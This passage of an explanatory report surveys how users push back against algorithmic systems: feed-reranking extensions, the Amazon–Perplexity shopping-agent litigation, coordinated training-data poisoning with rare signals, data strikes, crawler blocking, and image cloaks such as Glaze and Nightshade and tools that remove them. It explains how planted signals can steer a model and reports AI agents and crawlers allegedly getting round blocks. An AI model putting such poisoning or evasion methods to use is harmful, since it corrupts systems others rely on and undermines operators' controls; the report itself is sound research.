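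People who can make thousands of queries still do better alone. They reached 97.9% accuracy, while the group never got past about 83% because its pattern had to work on every beaver photo and so couldn't be tailored to each one.

### Where a better label doesn't help

The experiments were easier for the group than a real website would be. The group's public images came from the same collections as the classifier's training data, and the classifier never changed. A real operator may update its model often, and after each update the group would have to check its patterns and perhaps build a new copy. An operator could also return only a tag, without the probabilities the group learns from.

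Bhange and colleagues argue that a photo site has little reason to fight the method, since it would presumably prefer correct tags too. They tested one defence, adding random noise to the pictures. It weakened the correction but also made the classifier less accurate for the groups it already served badly.

The operator's incentives change when the system distributes something scarce. A correct tag on one person's photo takes nothing from anyone else, but if a hiring filter passes ten CVs to the employer, an applicant who moves into the top ten pushes someone else out. This is displacement, in which a harm moves from the protected person to someone else. The employer might well object too.

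Some systems cause harm that greater accuracy can't fix. Bhange and colleagues acknowledge this about their own face experiment. A classifier that sorts everyone into men and women has no correct answer for a non-binary person, however accurate it is for other groups. In such cases they suggest refusing to use the system, opting out or contesting it.

### Reordering a feed after it arrives

People can filter a system's output without having a copy of its model. A social media site ranks the posts it sends to a user's browser, but a browser extension can rearrange or hide them before they appear. Users can still reach a post by scrolling if the extension moves it down instead of hiding it.

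Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this on X, without the company's involvement, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants used X with an extension the researchers had written. It sent incoming posts to a large language model to detect antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party. The extension moved posts with such content down for some participants and up for others, and left the order unchanged for comparison groups.

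The participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing less of the hostile material made them more than two points warmer, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. They compared the effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

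Because the experiment assigned feeds at random, the result is good evidence that the order of posts caused the change. Two points out of 100 is a small shift for any one person, but it came from ten days of reordering some posts. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last, grow or fade over a year of use.

The study also tested the effect of a filter more than whether people would choose to use one. The researchers chose which posts to move, recruited the participants and supplied the language model. A public version would need someone to pay for checking every post, and users would have to trust its makers' definition of hostility. People who enjoy partisan fights might never install it, even though their feeds may contain the most hostile material.

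### Sending an agent instead

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task for a person. A shopper who asks one to find and buy a kettle needn't look at the shop's pages. The agent does the clicking and decides which of the shop's offers the shopper hears about.

Amazon has tried to keep such agents out. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

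The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that had also worried researchers who use test accounts. In March 2026 a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and permission from the account holders made no difference. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

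On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The court asked who was entering Amazon's computers, which depended on how the Assistant works, and didn't decide whose permission counts. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

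The judges concluded that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. They found the same under California's computer-crime law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief against Amazon's position, notes that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the federal Act could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

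The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning rather than deciding the whole case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the answer could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The judges also did not decide claims based on contract or other civil wrongs.

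Even so, the reasoning should reassure people who write feed extensions, because these also work on pages that the user's own browser has loaded. EFF says that developers who make tools for using websites in new ways often worry about the Act.

Amazon has continued its case against Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case was back in the district court by then, and the contract question was still undecided. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

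None of this shows that agents protect shoppers. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, and the Ninth Circuit found the evidence for this weak and abstract. But the judges were considering whether Amazon needed urgent protection, and nobody had compared the Assistant's purchases with those of people shopping for themselves. An agent is also an optimized system with its own operator, so a shopper who relies on the Assistant shifts some reliance from Amazon's ranking to Perplexity's judgement of what makes a good buy.

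### Who can use these protections

People have to notice a harm before they can do anything about it. The photographer can see a wrong tag, but a job applicant who gets no reply can't see whether anything went wrong. Similarly, users of feed extensions can't easily tell which posts X has left out. The extensions can rearrange the posts X sends, but they can't restore the missing ones.

The right tool may not exist for the device a person uses, since browser extensions don't work in phone apps. Non-users have even fewer options. No software that a resident of Leonia could install would change the directions Waze gives to a driver coming off the highway.

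Someone who has identified a harm and found a tool to limit it still needs access to the system. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that got round it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. A volunteer who maintains a free extension probably can't respond as quickly as a company with paid engineers.

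Amazon next acted against Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions the shoppers had agreed to. Constantin reports several complaints from Amazon, including that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

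A shop has good reason to worry about stolen passwords, and it can't easily check a program that hides what it is. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. For a shopper who thinks those pages serve Amazon's interests, bypassing them is the reason to use an agent. Requiring agents to identify themselves would address part of the security concern, but it would also make them easier to block.

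The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives users little protection against such a block. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. Amazon may not need to sue, since it could close a customer's account.

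## Can a coordinated group steer what a system learns?

A pattern that corrects a photo site's tags has to go onto every new picture, and it may stop working when the site updates its model. Many operators retrain their models on user data, so users who change their data together may also be able to change what the next model learns.

In algorithmic collective action, a group coordinates changes to its own data or behaviour to steer an operator's algorithm. Participants keep supplying their data in an altered form, whereas in a data strike they withhold it. Attackers use much the same technique to damage models. Security researchers call it data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to succeed.

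### Planting a signal

A hypothetical freelancing site has 100,000 profiles. A model labels each profile with a skill, and clients search by those labels. Five hundred freelancers want the model to label them as database administrators. They agree to insert an unusual dash (their signal) throughout their profiles and to list database administration (their target label) as their skill.

When the operator next trains its model, it uses a mixture of the group's data and everyone else's:

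P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

P₀ is the ordinary data, P* is the data that members produce by following their rule, and α is the members' share of all profiles, here 0.5%. To measure success, Hardt and colleagues add the signal to randomly chosen ordinary profiles and count how many of them the new model assigns the target label.

Suppose ten other people happen to use the same dash, and none of them lists database administration. Of the 510 profiles with the dash, 500 (98%) have the target label, so a well-trained model will learn to link the dash to the label. If 1,990 others use the dash, only 500 of 2,490 profiles (20%) have the target label. The plan will fail if most of the others share a different label, such as web developer.

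The group doesn't need a majority, though. Its label only has to be more common than any other label among profiles with the dash. If the 1,990 were spread evenly over ten other skills, each would have 199 profiles, and database administration would still be the most common label.

### How much success a group can count on

Hardt and colleagues turned this reasoning into a guarantee. For an ideal model, which always picks the most likely label, it is

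S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ

S(α) is the success rate of a group with share α. The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary profiles per group member, and ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary profiles that already carry the signal. Their product is the number of ordinary profiles with the signal per member. Δ measures how far the target label trails the most common label among ordinary profiles with the signal, in the worst case. It ranges from 0, when the target label is already the most common, to 1, when those profiles always have the same rival label.

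With ten outsiders and 500 members, the ratio is 10/500 = 0.02. Even if Δ is 1, the group is guaranteed a success rate of at least 98%, because ten rival profiles can outweigh at most ten of the members' profiles. With 1,990 outsiders, the ratio is 3.98. If Δ is 1, the lower bound on the success rate is negative, so it guarantees nothing. If the outsiders are spread evenly over ten other labels, Δ is 0.1 and the guaranteed success rate is about 60%.

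Real models aren't ideal. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give the version that allows for this:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the model's distance from the ideal one. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee in the first example drops from 98% to 97.5%. Published versions of the guarantee treat ε differently, and Hardt and colleagues corrected theirs in 2024, but they all give the same result when ε is zero.

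The formula also gives the critical mass, the smallest group that can reach a chosen success rate. If one ordinary profile in 10,000 carries the signal, 100 members out of 100,000 are enough for 90% success, even with Δ at 1. If one in 50 carries it, guaranteeing the same rate takes nearly 17,000 members. A group can therefore recruit far fewer people if it chooses a rare signal.

Members can't always change their labels, because a site might award them itself, for example after a skills test. In that case, only members who already have the target label can help, by adding the signal to their profiles. If each kind of profile has a one-in-ten chance of having the label, about 50 of the 500 members can take part, and the guarantee for an ideal model falls from 98% to about 82%.

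### Why erasing is harder

A group may instead want a model to ignore something. Video creators, for example, might not want a video's length to affect its ranking. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Each member gives a video the label that would be most likely if nobody knew its length. If enough members do this, length stops predicting the label.

Success is now the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without the information. For an ideal model, the guarantee is 1 − 2((1 − α)/α)τ, where τ (tau) is the largest change the information makes to any label's probability, averaged over all cases. Even if τ is only one percentage point, the group needs a sixth of all the data to be guaranteed 90% success, whereas the rare dash needed a tenth of 1%.

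Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that a group planting a signal can choose one that hardly anyone else uses, but a group trying to erase a link has to outweigh all the ordinary data that support it. This is a problem for people who want to stop a system from discriminating against them. If a hiring model marks people down for a career break, it may be easier to teach the model to respond to a planted signal than to make it ignore the break.

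Erasing also takes more knowledge, because members have to know how labels and features are related in the ordinary data. One person can't easily find this out, but a group can estimate it by pooling members' records.

### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. The imaginary group inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words in its members' résumés. They varied the size of the group and the details of the plan over more than 2,000 training runs.

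When members changed both the text and the label, they reliably controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or about 1% of all résumés for database administrators and 5% for the much more common label of software developers. This usually got the label onto the model's list of predictions, but didn't reliably make it the first choice.

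One experiment tested the theory by scrambling some of the training labels at random. This weakened the ordinary links between text and skills, and text-only groups became much better at controlling the model's first choice. Longer training also helped the groups, so an operator that trains its model thoroughly may make it easier to steer. The spacing of the dashes made little difference, because the dash was rare however often a member used it.

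To calculate these success rates, the researchers added the dash to every test résumé and counted a success whenever the model predicted the target skill, whether or not the person had it. If a group taught a real site's model to link the dash to a skill, clients looking for a database administrator would find people who had never run a database. Freelancers whose skills the model had missed could use the dash to correct the mistake, but anyone else who knew about it could use it to appear to have skills they lacked.

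### Promoting a song from a few hundred playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied a plan that required no false statements. Fans of a little-known artist add one new song to each of their playlists, hoping that a streaming service will recommend it to other people. Unlike the freelancers, the fans control nothing when the service makes a recommendation, because the listeners they want to reach aren't part of the group.

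The researchers used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. The model suggests what should come next in a playlist based on the songs already in it. They trained it on a million playlists that US Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017, minus 20,000 set aside for validation and testing.

The new song's position mattered a great deal. A small group did best by putting it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, and it has few examples of what follows a rare song, so a single placement can outweigh the existing pattern. A rare dash gives the freelancers the same advantage.

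Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, the share of test playlists that get the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists that the group edited. Multiplying amplification by the group's share gives the song's reach.

| Group's share of playlists | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Playlists reached, after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
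| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

At its peak the amplification reached 25, and the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give the group's size inconsistently, as 60 playlists in one passage and 0.025% of playlists (about 250) in another. Either way the group is tiny, and the song's reach is small too. With an amplification of 25, a group with 0.025% of playlists gets the song recommended to about one playlist in 160. For an unknown artist that could still be a large audience.

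Bigger groups did better with a different plan, placing the song just before the most popular song in each playlist. A group with 2% of the playlists achieved an amplification of about 10, which means roughly a fifth of playlists got the song as a recommendation. Putting the song in the same numbered position in every playlist had almost no effect.

To find the rarest songs, fans need to know how often each song appears in the service's data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried using the play counts that Spotify displays on its website. The counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2017 or earlier, but a group with 1% of the playlists still got more than 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% got about half.

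The plan did little harm to anyone else. Even when the group had more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations replaced a song that suited the listener. The lost recommendations came from songs at every level of popularity, and no single rival artist suffered much. The main risk is that the method isn't limited to unknown artists. Stars have more fans to organise, and a company that controls thousands of playlists could use the method without organising anyone.

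### Ten loans

Kulynych and colleagues used their two-level formula to design a plan for borrowers. Some applicants with little money in their accounts would repay a loan, but the bank's model wrongly refuses them. Volunteers who resemble these applicants take out and repay loans that the current model will approve. When the bank retrains its model, the new records make it less likely to refuse such applicants.

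The simulation used records of 1,000 German loans, 70% of which the borrowers had repaid. The researchers trained a simple model on 800 of the records, and it correctly predicted the outcome of 75.5% of the rest. They then searched for the loans that would help the target group most. Adding ten loans reduced wrongful refusals in that group by nine. The reduction was seven when other customers' loans also entered the data before the bank retrained the model.

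Wrongful approvals rose at the same time, sharply from the seventh added loan, when the additions began to change how the model treated a loan's purpose. The plan moved part of the harm to the bank, which would lend to more people who couldn't repay.

The search in this simulation used the bank's own training data, which a real group wouldn't have. Kulynych and colleagues reply that data designed to change one model often changes similar models too, especially simple ones. Scale is also a problem, because the ten loans made up 1.25% of the training data, and the same share of a million loans would be 12,500. Each volunteer would have to pay interest and risk their own credit, whereas adding a song to a playlist takes only a few seconds.

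### No field results yet

All three experiments were simulations, so none measured a real group's effect on a live service. The résumés, playlists and loan records came from real people, but researchers decided which records belonged to the group, edited them by computer and trained the models themselves. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave the app that would coordinate the fans to future work. Workers have acted together against live algorithms, as DoorDash couriers did in #DeclineNow, but their campaign doesn't show what a model would learn from edited data.

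The simulated groups had several advantages over real ones. Every member followed the instructions exactly. The operator retrained on schedule and used all the data it received, including odd symbols and sudden changes. In the résumé and playlist studies, the members were also a random sample of users, whereas an artist's real fans probably have similar tastes and playlists. The results are good evidence that a small amount of coordinated data can change a model of this kind, but much weaker evidence that 125 freelancers could do it to a company that was watching for them.

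### Training that protects privacy

Some operators might resist a group without meaning to, by training their models with differential privacy. This method keeps a model from revealing much about any one person in the data. Models learn through many small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change an adjustment, then adds random noise. Both steps weaken a group's influence, because the group acts through its members' examples.

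In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found that stronger privacy raised the critical mass on all four datasets they tested: résumés, bank-marketing records and two image collections. But large enough groups could still succeed, and the stronger settings made the operator's model less accurate. They conclude that a firm can't use privacy to shut out a large group without making its own model uncompetitive.

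The mathematics of the privacy guarantee helps explain why. An operator chooses a "privacy budget", and a smaller budget means stronger protection. With a budget of 1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7 (leaving aside a tiny allowance for exceptions). For a group, the budget is multiplied by the number of members. Ten people therefore have a budget of 10, which raises the maximum factor to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee barely limits their combined influence.

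Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action, though they found no specific evidence that any company has done so. Privacy may also help a group form, because people who fear retaliation might be more willing to join if the model is less likely to reveal that they took part.

### Recruiting members who follow the plan

People may prefer to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model from economics. A member gets the benefit of the group's success, S, minus the cost of taking part, c. An outsider gets some fraction of the benefit, γS, at no cost. Joining pays only if

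S > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose the burden of joining is a fifth of the value of complete success. If outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the success rate passes 0.2/0.5 = 40%. Above that rate the group can grow by itself, but its first members join at a loss, so somebody may have to pay or persuade them. If outsiders get nine tenths of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible, so nobody would join out of self-interest alone.

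The freelancers' dash is easy to exploit in this way because anyone who hears about it can use it. Outsiders who copy the dash but keep their own skill labels also add to the rival profiles that weaken the link when the operator next trains its model.

Karan and colleagues found that careless members can do a group more harm than good, so recruiting as many people as possible may not help. They repeated the résumé experiment with some members making plausible mistakes, such as inserting the wrong character or putting the right one in the wrong places. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%.

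In one comparison, a group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than a group with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group did worse even though it had more correct résumés (0.3% of the total, against 0.225%), so its members' mistakes must have interfered with the signal. In the theory, this happens when mistaken members produce something that looks like the group's signal but carries a different label. An organiser may gain more from checking existing members' work than from doubling their number.

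### When two groups collide

A popular platform could attract several groups at once. If a second group of 500 freelancers uses the same dash and the same target label, the two groups act as one group of 1,000. If the second group uses a signal that doesn't overlap with the first group's, each group can rely only on its own 500 members. If the second group uses the same dash for a different label, the two groups tie, and neither can count on success.

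Battiloro and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for groups of equal size. They illustrated it with simulated records from a city that uses a model to choose among four climate measures, such as planting trees or opening cooling centres. Four neighbourhood groups together edited 40% of the records, all using the same signal. For groups of similar size, the guaranteed success rate averaged 97% when they wanted the same measure and was close to zero when they wanted different ones.

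They also compared their guarantees with the success of trained models on invented data and US census data. The models did at least as well as the guarantee in 118 of 120 tests, but in more than a quarter of the set-ups the formula guaranteed nothing, so the models could not have done worse.

Groups trying to steer the same system can interfere with each other without knowing it. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) simulated two groups that altered the same collection of résumés. Each could achieve nearly 100% success alone, but in the worst cases this fell to about 25% when both acted. In one experiment, the groups altered the résumés with different characters and had different target jobs, so they had no apparent reason to conflict. But the software that prepares text for the model converted both characters into the same code. The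 model therefore received one signal with two competing labels, and one group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

The same researchers simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to promote or demote particular films in the rankings. A group of promoters and a group of demoters undermined each other even when their members had very different tastes and targeted different films. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

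Groups could avoid some collisions by sharing their plans. Battiloro and colleagues suggest that the platform or a trusted third party could publish a combined figure for how much a given signal conflicts with the other groups' data, without revealing what each group is doing. An operator that doesn't want anyone to steer its model has little reason to help, so the task would probably fall to a union or a campaign organisation. It would have to keep the groups' signals secret, because the operator could use a list of them to decide what to filter out.

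## Does withholding or spoiling data work?

The freelancers and music fans in those simulations kept supplying data because they wanted to teach a model something. But an illustrator whose style an image generator copies wants the model to learn less from their work, or nothing.

People can withhold their data, as a film fan does by deleting every rating on an account. They can also make it unusable, or "unlearnable", for example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph so that a model learns nothing useful from it. A third option is to make the data misleading, or "poison" it, so that the model learns something false. In practice, the last two methods overlap. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that unlearnable data resemble the kind of poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance. They differ mainly in purpose, since unlearnable data are meant to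 protect the data and poisoning is meant to sabotage the model.

All of these tactics depend on data leverage, which is the power people have over an operator because its system needs their data.

### What a data strike costs the operator

In a data strike, people coordinate to delete their data or stop producing it. Strikers can keep using the service, whereas boycotters leave. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes and boycotts against a film recommender to see how many people it would take to make its recommendations worse.

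The experiments used two public collections of film ratings, one with a million ratings from 6,040 people and one with 20 million ratings. In each run, the researchers removed a random group's ratings and trained a standard recommender on the rest. Strikers then got the same list as any anonymous visitor, with films ranked by average rating, while boycotters got no recommendations.

The researchers tested the recommender on some of each person's ratings, which they had held back. If someone had liked ten of their held-back films, meaning they gave them four stars or more, the researchers counted how many of those ten were among the recommender's top ten picks from that person's held-back films. In the smaller collection, the recommender found 77.4% of the liked films with everyone's data and 76.7% when 30% of users went on strike.

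The strike's effect looks small because personalisation added only 1.4 percentage points over ranking films by average rating, which uses no personal data and still found about 76%. The strike removed half of that gain. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered the recommender's accuracy to that of a method from 1999.

| Effect of a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
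| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The last row is discouraging for anyone planning to strike against a large company. In a large collection of ratings, many users have similar tastes, so the remaining ratings contain most of the information the strikers removed. Over three quarters of users had to strike before non-strikers in the larger collection lost as much as those in the smaller one. Most of the damage came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse.

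A boycott had a much larger effect, mostly because the measure counts every film a departed user liked as a miss. When 30% of users left the smaller service, the share of liked films it found fell from 77.4% to 53.9%. Losing those users would by itself have lowered the share to about 54.2%, so the missing data accounted for only about 0.3 points of the drop.

Vincent and colleagues argue that small losses of accuracy can be expensive, and cite Netflix's estimate that personalisation was worth $1 billion. A strike wouldn't necessarily cost Netflix half of that, since Netflix has far more data than either collection contains. The 30% turnout is also optimistic. It comes from surveys in which 28% to 35% of people in Europe and the US said they had ever boycotted or bought a product for political reasons. Getting that many people to join one campaign is much harder.

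Smaller strikes can still affect a particular group of users. When half the women in the smaller collection went on strike, the recommender's score fell about four times as much for the other women as for the men. For users under 18, the ratio was nine. Such a strike could push that group towards a competitor, but it mostly hurts people like the strikers, some of whom may depend on the service.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The recommender learned only from star ratings, whereas commercial services also learn from what people click and watch. The simulation couldn't show whether users would leave after getting worse recommendations, or whether a company would give in.

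### Why old data are harder to withdraw

In the simulated strikes, the operator deleted the strikers' past ratings and trained a new model without them, an advantage real strikers usually lack. Real users can stop producing much of their new data by browsing privately, not rating things and blocking trackers. But they need the operator to withdraw their old data, which usually takes a legal requirement such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to erasure with some exceptions.

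Deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The operator has to retrain the model or use machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing the influence of particular data after training. Outsiders can't easily check whether the operator has done either. If other companies have copied the data, the user has to find them and ask each one to delete it.

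A strike should therefore work best where old data are of little use. Vincent and colleagues mention reviews of a new television series and the location data that traffic apps use. A navigation app can't detect this morning's traffic jam from last year's trips.

### Refusing AI crawlers

Website owners can also refuse to supply data. AI companies collect much of their training text and images with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and copy them. Since the 1990s, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone, but a crawler that ignores the file can still read those pages.

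More crawlers have been ignoring robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, estimated that about 13% of AI bots' requests violated it in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits from publishers' worry about this, but even by its estimate, most requests complied.

Network providers can enforce a refusal by blocking the crawler before it reaches the site. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking works only if the provider recognises the crawler. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past such blocks, and Perplexity disputed the accusation. A site may also be reluctant to block a crawler that a search engine uses for its ordinary results, because the site could disappear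 from those results.

Websites can also set terms for AI companies. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that a group of publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, lets a site state in machine-readable form what an AI company must pay or do to use its pages. Such statements have some legal backing in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable copyright reservations and publish summaries of their training content (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, 2026).

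One site has little bargaining power, though, for much the same reason that a small data strike fails. If ten news sites report the same election result and nine refuse to license it, an AI company can get it from the tenth. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, add that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain through organisations that control access to large pools of work. They also want competition authorities to make clear that such alliances are lawful, because sellers who agree terms among themselves can break antitrust law. The paper doesn't test this plan, which also depends on closing other routes to the material, since a company that can get a pirated copy has no reason to negotiate.

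### How a cloak works

People who need to publish pictures, such as illustrators who find clients by showing work online, can't withhold them. They can instead add a cloak before publishing, which is a slight change to a picture intended to make models trained on it learn the wrong thing.

Fawkes, which researchers released in July 2020, cloaks faces. A face-recognition system typically uses a model, g, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that describes the face. To identify a new photo x, the system searches its labelled pictures for the x′ that makes the distance

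‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

as small as possible, and returns the name attached to x′. Fawkes alters the photos a person posts so that their numbers end up far from those of the person's real face. If a company scrapes the altered photos and later runs a security-camera image through its system, the closest match should be somebody else.

Glaze applies a similar idea to artistic style. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the steps. The software compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain, and chooses one that is different enough to mislead a model but similar enough to keep the changes faint. It then makes a hidden copy of the picture in the chosen style, x_T, and looks for a pattern δ that solves

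minimise over δ: ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_T)‖

subject to: the visible difference between x and x + δ stays below a limit

Here φ is a model that turns an image into numbers describing its features, much as g does for faces. The published picture x + δ looks almost like the original x to a person, but a model with features like φ's computes features for it that are more like those of x_T. Someone who trains an image generator on an illustrator's cloaked drawings should therefore get imitations in the wrong style.

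Nightshade goes further by trying to damage what the model learns about ordinary things. It alters a picture of a dog so that the model processes it as a cat, while people still see a dog and the caption is still "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when asked for dogs. Martin and colleagues explain that even tens of them can have a large effect because a training collection may have few images of any one concept. The freelancers' rare dash worked for a similar reason. The damage can also spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

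Glaze protects an artist's own style, and Nightshade makes scraping risky for the company that does it. Nightshade would also harm some people who use the company's image generator but had no part in the scraping. Both tools are popular with artists, and according to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded them almost nine million times in total.

### The trainer moves second

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with face cloaks that better software can't easily fix. Once a company has copied a cloaked picture, the person can't change the cloak on that copy. The company can keep it for years and train on it with any method, so the cloak has to fool every future model the company might use.

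The researchers tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's pictures in the training set, then measured how often the system failed to recognise that person in ordinary photos. They repeated the test with 20 people, using Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey.

One older recognition model failed on 55% to 77% of cloaked users' photos, compared with 8% for people who hadn't used a cloak. Because the cloaking tools were public, the researchers could then train the model on other people's pictures, with and without cloaks. After that training, it recognised cloaked users as reliably as everyone else. A separate detector picked out cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision, so a company could also discard them and keep any uncloaked ones.

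A company could overcome the cloaks without even knowing about them, by using a newer model. The updated version of Fawkes, released in April 2021, completely defeated the model it was designed against but failed against MagFace, a recognition model published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a system that the researchers built from a newer general-purpose image model.

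Updating the cloak did little to protect people who had already posted pictures with the old one. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the improved one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the model that the improved version was designed to defeat. A single uncloaked picture could greatly weaken the protection. Most people already have uncloaked pictures online, and a face changes slowly enough that a system trained on photos of a 20-year-old can recognise the same person at 30.

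Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a new cloak can't protect a face that an old cloak has already exposed, so cloaking doesn't fit the common description of security as an arms race, in which each new attack prompts a new defence. They conclude that people need laws against intrusive face recognition. They also worry that cloaks could leave some users worse off by encouraging them to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

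The tests used tidy collections of celebrity photos and one cloaked person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. But the measure of success favored the cloaks, because it counted any wrong first guess by the system as a success, whereas police might be happy with a list of 50 candidates.

### Taking the cloak off a picture

Artists' cloaks have the same weakness, and several teams have found ways to remove them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognise and remove the cloaks, using examples they made with the public protection tools. It detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. They report that it also works against Glaze. Martin and colleagues suggest that detection is so easy because the patterns Glaze and Nightshade add are regular and closely follow the content of the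 picture. They add that using both tools on one picture makes the traces more obvious.

Removing image protections no longer requires specialised software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI image editors on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against face manipulation. The editors weakened or removed all six, and the more advanced editors generally did better. This supports the argument about timing, since the editors will keep improving while the published pictures stay the same.

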